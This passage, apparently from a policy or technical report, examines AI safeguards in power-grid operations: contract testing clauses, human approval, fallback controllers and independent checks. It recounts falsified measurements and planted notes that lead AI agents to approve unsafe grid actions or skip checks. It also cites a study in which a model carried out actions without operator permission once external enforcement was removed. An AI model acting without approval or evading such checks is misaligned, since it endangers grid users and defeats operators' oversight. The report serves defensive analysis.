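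EEI's clauses also give the utility a licence to use the vendor's AI systems, "including all Training Data, and underlying algorithms". A vendor that agreed to this would find it harder to refuse a white-box test, although the right to use these systems may not include the right to inspect them. Many vendors would probably reject the wording, since their algorithms are much of what they sell and the training data may belong to other customers.

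The model contract clauses don't show what vendors accept, and most signed contracts are private. Public tenders would be better evidence of what utilities ask for. A fair sample would include every tender for forecasting or AI software from a chosen group of publicly owned utilities over several years. Searching only for tenders that mention robustness would make such requests look more common than they are. Even a fair sample would provide little evidence about investor-owned utilities, which have less obligation to publish their purchases.

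### Guidance and contracts compared

The table compares the documents with the four parts of a testable requirement.

| Document | What an attacker can alter | Outcome measured | Pass mark | Evidence and retesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance from CISA and partners | Model inputs and training data, with no amounts | Left to the operator | None for attacks | Staged tests and regular red teaming, all voluntary |
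| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Model inputs and training data, with no amounts | Left to the organisation | None | Documented evaluation, voluntary |
| NIST critical infrastructure profile (Sheh and Stanley) | Model inputs, with no amounts | Not specified in the concept note | None in the concept note | Plans to support rigorous testing |
| ETSI standard | Model inputs and training data, with no amounts | Whether the system withstands attacks | None | Tests required before release and use; retesting recommended after major updates |
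| CIP-013 | Not specified for model inputs | Whether the utility followed its plan | Set in the plan | Records for auditors; the proposed version adds reassessments |
| EEI model clauses | The utility's data and the vendor's software, with no amounts | Mainly disclosure, notification and repair | Deadlines for some duties, none for a model's output | Security documents; AI testing as the utility defines it |

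These documents are better at identifying kinds of attack than at limiting their effects. The missing pass marks are understandable, because utilities hold different amounts of reserve and a general standard can't account for each one. The lack of firm rules on retesting is harder to excuse, because a document can require a new test after a major change at any utility.

### What a utility could add

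A utility that used EEI's clauses could define "testing" using the example clause for the forecaster with 25 weather stations, which sets a limit of 200 megawatts. That clause requires a full search after every retraining, but less frequent full searches might be enough. After each monthly retraining, the vendor could test the model on the most damaging temperatures from the last full search, which would take very little time. Those temperatures lowered the forecast by 180 megawatts in the earlier example. If they lowered the new model's forecast by more than 190 megawatts, the vendor would have to run a full search before the utility used the model. This shorter test could miss a new weakness that only other temperatures would expose, so the contract should also require a full search every year and after any change to the model's design.

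Liability for wrong forecasts would give vendors a reason to test carefully, but it couldn't replace the test. If a bad forecast forced a utility to buy emergency power for 20 hours at Santee Cooper's upper figure of $100,000 an hour, the loss would be $2 million. Vendors often limit their liability to roughly what the customer pays them. If the forecaster costs $300,000 a year and the contract sets the limit at one year's fees, the utility would bear $1.7 million of that loss. A higher limit would probably raise the price, and a small vendor might be unable to pay anyway.

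The vendor and the utility might also disagree about who was at fault for the loss. The vendor could say its model worked correctly and the weather supplier sent false data. The limits in the test could settle this in advance. If no more than five temperatures were wrong, each by no more than 3 °C, and the forecast still fell by more than 200 megawatts, the vendor would be responsible up to its liability limit. If all 25 were wrong, the utility would bear the loss or try to recover it from the weather supplier. The vendor would then have a financial reason to search hard for the worst case, and the utility would have one to prevent attackers from altering more than five temperatures.

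## Human approval and fallback systems as AI gains autonomy

If a robustness test misses a weakness, or a utility never runs a test, the remaining protection is an operator who rejects the model's output or a fallback system that replaces it. Both work only if a person or an automated check detects the bad output in time and a better answer is available.

NERC's white paper leaves final decisions to operators. CISA wants a human in the loop and advises against using language models for safety decisions. If AI changes control logic, CISA recommends that a safety threshold, a different sensor or a change in the equipment's state trigger human involvement. It also suggests training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration sensors or their own senses.

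This advice doesn't specify how quickly or how reliably a person must catch an error. Xie finds the same gap in research, where authors often discuss human oversight but rarely set concrete requirements for intervening, handling alarms or undoing an action.

### Whether operators would notice

Giving operators the final say is useful only if they know when to overrule the tool. In the survey for NERC's white paper, 47% disagreed that they would know when a tool gives a bad answer, which is about 22 people if all 47 respondents answered the question. The sample is small, and the question measures confidence rather than ability, so some of those who agreed may be wrong about that.

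Human approval probably becomes a weaker safeguard after a long run of good AI recommendations. Suppose an operator receives 40 recommendations a shift and one in 2,000 is dangerously wrong, so a bad one appears about once every 50 shifts. Spending two minutes checking each recommendation would take 80 minutes a shift and almost never find an error, so an operator who stops checking will look more efficient for months. An attacker could also time a bad recommendation for a storm, when operators are too busy to check it.

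*High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) describes working conditions that add to the difficulty. Repetitive tasks can be so dull that staff stop paying enough attention, while a major disturbance can set off hundreds or thousands of alarms. Operators must also remain able to perform some important tasks that are so rare they may never do them in their careers. Taking over from a failed model in an emergency could easily become one of these tasks.

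They also note that control-room tools are poorly linked, so staff have to compare the outputs themselves. An assistant that combined the outputs into one summary would save work, but staff would lose a chance to notice that two tools disagree.

CISA warns that AI can lead to over-reliance and lost skills, and that its false alarms can distract operators and lead to further mistakes. Utility Dive reports that New York's audit of utilities' AI use cites a risk in "growing dependency". These warnings are informed judgement, not measurements of how often grid operators accept false advice. A utility could measure that in its existing training simulators by mixing plausible false recommendations with good ones and counting how many of the false ones operators catch.

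Explanations might help operators catch more faulty AI outputs. CISA suggests asking for outputs that document how the system reached its decision, but says it is an open question whether current techniques are adequate for operational technology. Sánchez and colleagues found that explanations can also help attackers mislead a model, poison its training data or copy it.

### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a blackout that began in Ohio spread to eight north-eastern states and Canada. The alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had failed at about 14:14, according to BTW Media. Shortly after 15:05, the utility lost its first 345-kilovolt line to a tree. Over about the next hour, more lines failed and the voltage fell, until nobody could stop the failures from spreading across the region.

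FirstEnergy's operators therefore had more than 50 minutes before that first line failed, and about an hour after. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* found that the company had no procedures to ensure operators always knew whether their monitoring tools were working. The company also did not routinely use effective contingency analysis, which might have warned them in another way.

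Investigators concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. Few operators would cut off part of a city without strong evidence that they had to, and the alarms that should have provided some of that evidence were silent. The operators had the authority to act, which is roughly what "final say" means, but did not know they needed to.

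Failed software contributed to the blackout, but NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejects explanations such as "the alarm processor failed" and traces the causes to decisions by people and organisations, including poor control of trees near power lines. The blackout is therefore weak evidence that losing a monitoring tool is enough to cause a disaster, but much better evidence that human backup can fail when operators are not told they are the backup.

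None of the control-software failures that NERC counted between 2018 and 2020 caused a loss of customer load, but the count includes only failures that companies noticed. NERC's standards now require a separate monitor for alarm software, which should catch a fault like FirstEnergy's, though not a model misled by false data.

### How a fallback works

A fallback needs limits that the model cannot change, a rule for when to switch, a simpler controller to switch to, and independent data for the check. The hypothetical voltage controller at a small substation shows how these parts work together. It adjusts a transformer to keep the voltage between 0.95 and 1.05 times its nominal value. Software outside the model checks each adjustment before it reaches the transformer:

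$$u = \begin{cases} u_m & \text{if } 0.95 \le y + s(u_m) \le 1.05 \;\text{ and }\; |y - z| \le \delta \\ u_b & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $u_m$ is the adjustment the model proposes and $s(u_m)$ is the change in voltage it should cause. The model uses the voltage reading $z$, while $y$ comes from a separate meter. If the two readings differ by more than the tolerance $\delta$, or the adjustment would take the voltage outside its limits, the software uses the backup adjustment $u_b$ instead. The backup could lower the voltage by one step when $y$ is above 1.04 and raise it by one step when $y$ is below 0.96.

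Suppose each step changes the voltage by 0.006 and $\delta$ is 0.01. The true voltage is 1.045, but an attacker has changed the model's reading to 0.96. The model outputs a command to go up two steps, which would raise the true voltage to 1.057. The separate meter reads 1.045, so the software rejects the command on both grounds. The backup then lowers the voltage by one step, to 1.039.

A smaller falsification could pass the comparison of the two meters. A false reading of 1.036, for example, would differ from the separate meter's by only 0.009. A request for one step up would still fail the limit check, because that check uses the separate meter's reading and predicts 1.051. But if the separate meter read 0.003 too low, the software would predict 1.048 and allow the step, and the real voltage would exceed its limit by 0.001. The fallback can't prevent every violation, but any violation can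 be no larger than the combined errors in the separate meter and the predicted change.

The utility also needs a rule for returning control to the model. If control returned as soon as the readings agreed, an attacker could make the system switch back and forth repeatedly. It would be safer to keep the backup running until a person has investigated. An attacker might also trigger the fallback, so the backup has to be good enough to run for days.

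Cassiadoro and colleagues say that control-room staff accept a new tool only if they can take manual control when it malfunctions. CISA advises utilities to add instructions for bypassing or replacing an AI system to their existing safety and incident procedures. Instructions alone may not be enough, because if nobody has used a backup for three years, its settings may be outdated and staff may have forgotten how it works. Running a substation on its backup for a few days each year would reveal both problems.

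A load forecaster can use the same design, with a simpler backup forecast and a second weather supplier, if the operator holds extra reserve while using the backup.

### When the check reads the same false data

If the attacker controlled both meters in the example and set them to 0.96, the software would predict a safe voltage of 0.972 and allow the two steps up. The limits, the switching rule and the backup would work as designed, but the real voltage would still reach 1.057.

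*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) measured how much independent data matters when a separate program checks AI agents' requests on a simulated 123-bus distribution network. The agents asked to let solar plants export more power, and the program simulated the result and approved a request only if the voltages stayed within their limits. When an attacker falsified data from the solar plants, a program that relied on that data approved 95% of unsafe requests, even though it included bad-data detection. A program that also checked independent readings from customers' meters approved 3.1%.

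The independent check also rejected 22% of safe requests, all of which would have brought the voltage within 1% of its limit. Xia chose requests near the limit, so the percentages show which check is better but not how often either would fail on an ordinary day. The results also come from a single simulated network.

Independent data helped less when the software combined them with other data. Xia fed the same meter readings into the state estimator and compared this with checking them separately, at settings where both methods rejected equally many safe requests. The estimator-based check approved 32% of unsafe requests and the separate check approved 8%. A separate check can reject a request because of a single true reading, while an estimator weighs a few true readings against many false ones. Attackers who adapted to the separate check still got 20% of unsafe requests past it, compared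 with 78% for the estimator-based check.

Inaccurate records can cause the same problem without an attacker. Xia reports that TwinGridShield, an earlier program for checking language models' actions, accepted 30% of unsafe actions when its records overstated line capacity by 20%.

In further tests, language-model agents often compared the estimated voltages with the customers' meters without being told to. But a planted note or an error in the network records could still lead them to approve unsafe requests. The separate check blocked nearly all of these. When the agents could use that check as a tool, they did so in 93% to 100% of cases. Making it compulsory did not reduce violations, because the check had missed the ones that remained. A utility should probably make it compulsory anyway, since an attacker might one day use a note to persuade an agent to skip it.

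A human approver can fail in the same way as the program that approved 95% of unsafe requests. An operator who sees the same false state estimate as the agent will see a safe grid and a sensible request. Human approval adds independent protection only if the operator also sees data that reached the control room by another route. A second model from another vendor does not fully replace that separate data. Xia cites experiments in which separately developed versions of a program failed together more often than they would have if their faults were independent, and two models that read the same false data have even more in common.

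### When there is no time to approve

Approval is also worth less when the operator has little time to think. The table gives rough times for four decisions.

| Decision | Time available | What a person can usefully approve |
|---|---|---|
| Planned outage of a line | Hours or days | The particular request |
| Dispatch that uses a five-minute forecast | A few minutes | Unusually large changes |
| Emergency disconnection of customers | Seconds to minutes | A plan prepared earlier and, if there is time, the final order |
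| Disconnection of a faulty line by a relay | A fraction of a second | The relay's settings before it enters service |

ERCOT hopes that AI advice will speed up decisions in critical moments, but operators have the least time to question the advice in those moments. Reading a recommendation and checking one independent meter might take 30 seconds. If the voltage will collapse in ten seconds, an operator would have to approve the recommendation without checking it properly to act on it in time.

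Human approval of each action is too slow for the quickest decisions, so automatic limits have to replace it. People can still decide in advance when a controller may act, how large its actions may be and when to turn it off. Grid operators already do this with remedial action schemes, automatic systems that carry out a planned response, such as disconnecting a generator, when particular lines fail. Engineers can usually study every response of such a scheme beforehand, but a learned controller might choose one that nobody has studied, so it needs tighter limits.

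### AI agents in the control room

Most AI agents that companies presented for control rooms in 2025 and 2026 inform operators or make recommendations, so they rank low on the autonomy scale. The best-known example is CAISO's pilot of OATI's outage tools. Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025) called it the first time a US grid operator had used AI to streamline outage work. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* now describes the system as in production, with operators keeping final authority.

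Latitude Media reported that OATI's system points staff to the most relevant procedures. This weakens one safeguard, the engineer's own search. OATI is describing its own product, so its account is better evidence that CAISO uses the system than that the system is reliable. It would be more useful to know how often the system leaves out a document that would have changed the decision.

Alarm assistants weaken a similar safeguard. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents an alarm dashboard from NLR's eGridGPT project that runs its AI model on site, which can keep alarm data away from outside companies. But if an assistant ranked a real alarm too low, the operator might see a quiet screen, as FirstEnergy's operators did. Showing the number of unprocessed alarms next to the summary would be an easy way to reveal some of these mistakes.

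Agents that recommend actions also take over the choice of what to study. Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026) describes an agent that runs the analysis tools of a distribution control room and briefs the operators, who otherwise set up each study by hand. Amazon Web Services (2026) presented a "co-operator" that would draw on thousands of simulations and set out risks, consequences and options, with a human in the lead. Operators who set up a study themselves know which failures it covers, but if they receive only a briefing, they may not notice that the agent left out an important one.

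The evidence for these products is thin. Amazon Web Services offered a recorded demonstration, which shows that the software can work but not how often it fails. Argonne National Laboratory tested its GridMind agent on standard grid models with several language models, and reports that the agent consistently gave correct results.

GridMind takes its numbers from tested engineering software, so the language model has little chance to invent them. This is safer than PowerGraph-LLM's approach. According to *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), PowerGraph-LLM has the language model predict the result without a solver. But a solver that receives false measurements will still produce a precise but wrong answer, so these experiments provide little evidence about attacks on the data.

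### Agents that act after approval

Once an agent can prepare an action and carry it out, the operator no longer has to enter the command. This removes a small but useful safeguard, because typing a command forces a person to think about each part of it. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) tested a replacement for this safeguard on a simulation of the Greek transmission network that uses real measurements.

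The language model can only choose from a list of approved tools and fill in their settings. Separate software limits how many steps the model can take, takes every number in the answer directly from the grid software, and blocks any action with side effects until an operator approves it. Each approval works once and applies only to the exact action the operator saw, so the model cannot get approval for a harmless action and then carry out another.

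These rules held in all 1,416 runs with four language models, including runs with twelve kinds of adversarial input. A true failure rate of up to about 0.2% could still produce that result by chance. When Mylonas and colleagues removed the separate software, the same model carried out the action without permission in all 45 runs that required approval. This is strong evidence for enforcing approval outside the model. The enforcement took only 12 to 16 milliseconds per request.

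The result does not show that operators would judge requests well, since an operator who approved everything without reading it would also satisfy the rule. The main model also failed about 6% of its tasks while obeying all the rules. A number taken directly from the grid software is only as accurate as the measurements behind it. A follow-up experiment could give real operators a mix of safe and unsafe requests and measure how many of the unsafe ones they approve.

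The system keeps a permanent record of each run, which would help utilities reconstruct what an AI system had read and done. Wilden reported that most utilities could not do this. CISA also recommends recording an AI system's actions under a separate identity, so that investigators can distinguish them from an employee's.

Such safeguards seem to be uncommon in published systems. Mylonas and colleagues compared seven earlier grid assistants. Four of the publications described some form of checking, but none described a compulsory human approval step or software that blocks forbidden actions. A system may have safeguards that its publication leaves out, so a buyer should ask the vendor to demonstrate them.

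### Controllers that act alone

When a controller acts alone, no human reviews each action, so safety depends entirely on the controller's limits and fallback. Cassiadoro and colleagues give the example of HADREC, a project at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. It applies deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error, to real-time emergency control of the grid. Xie says that such agents can regulate voltage and frequency, but that the limits of safe behaviour remain unclear while they explore new actions or keep learning in use.

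Public evidence from live grids is scarce. Simulations are a sensible place to start because it would be too dangerous to let a controller learn by trial and error on a real city's grid. But a controller may exploit features of the simulator that a real grid lacks, and a simulation without false measurements doesn't test the controller against attacks. The US Energy Department could require recipients of the grid AI funding that Larson reported to publish results from tests using falsified measurements, including how often the fallback took over and what happened when it did.

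A utility could first run the controller without authority to act and compare its choices with what the existing equipment did. This would show how often the outside limits would have blocked the controller, but not how the grid would have responded, because its choices would never take effect. The utility could then let it make single-step adjustments at one substation, with a conventional controller ready to take over. The utility should freeze the model during the trial so that the results describe a single version of the controller.
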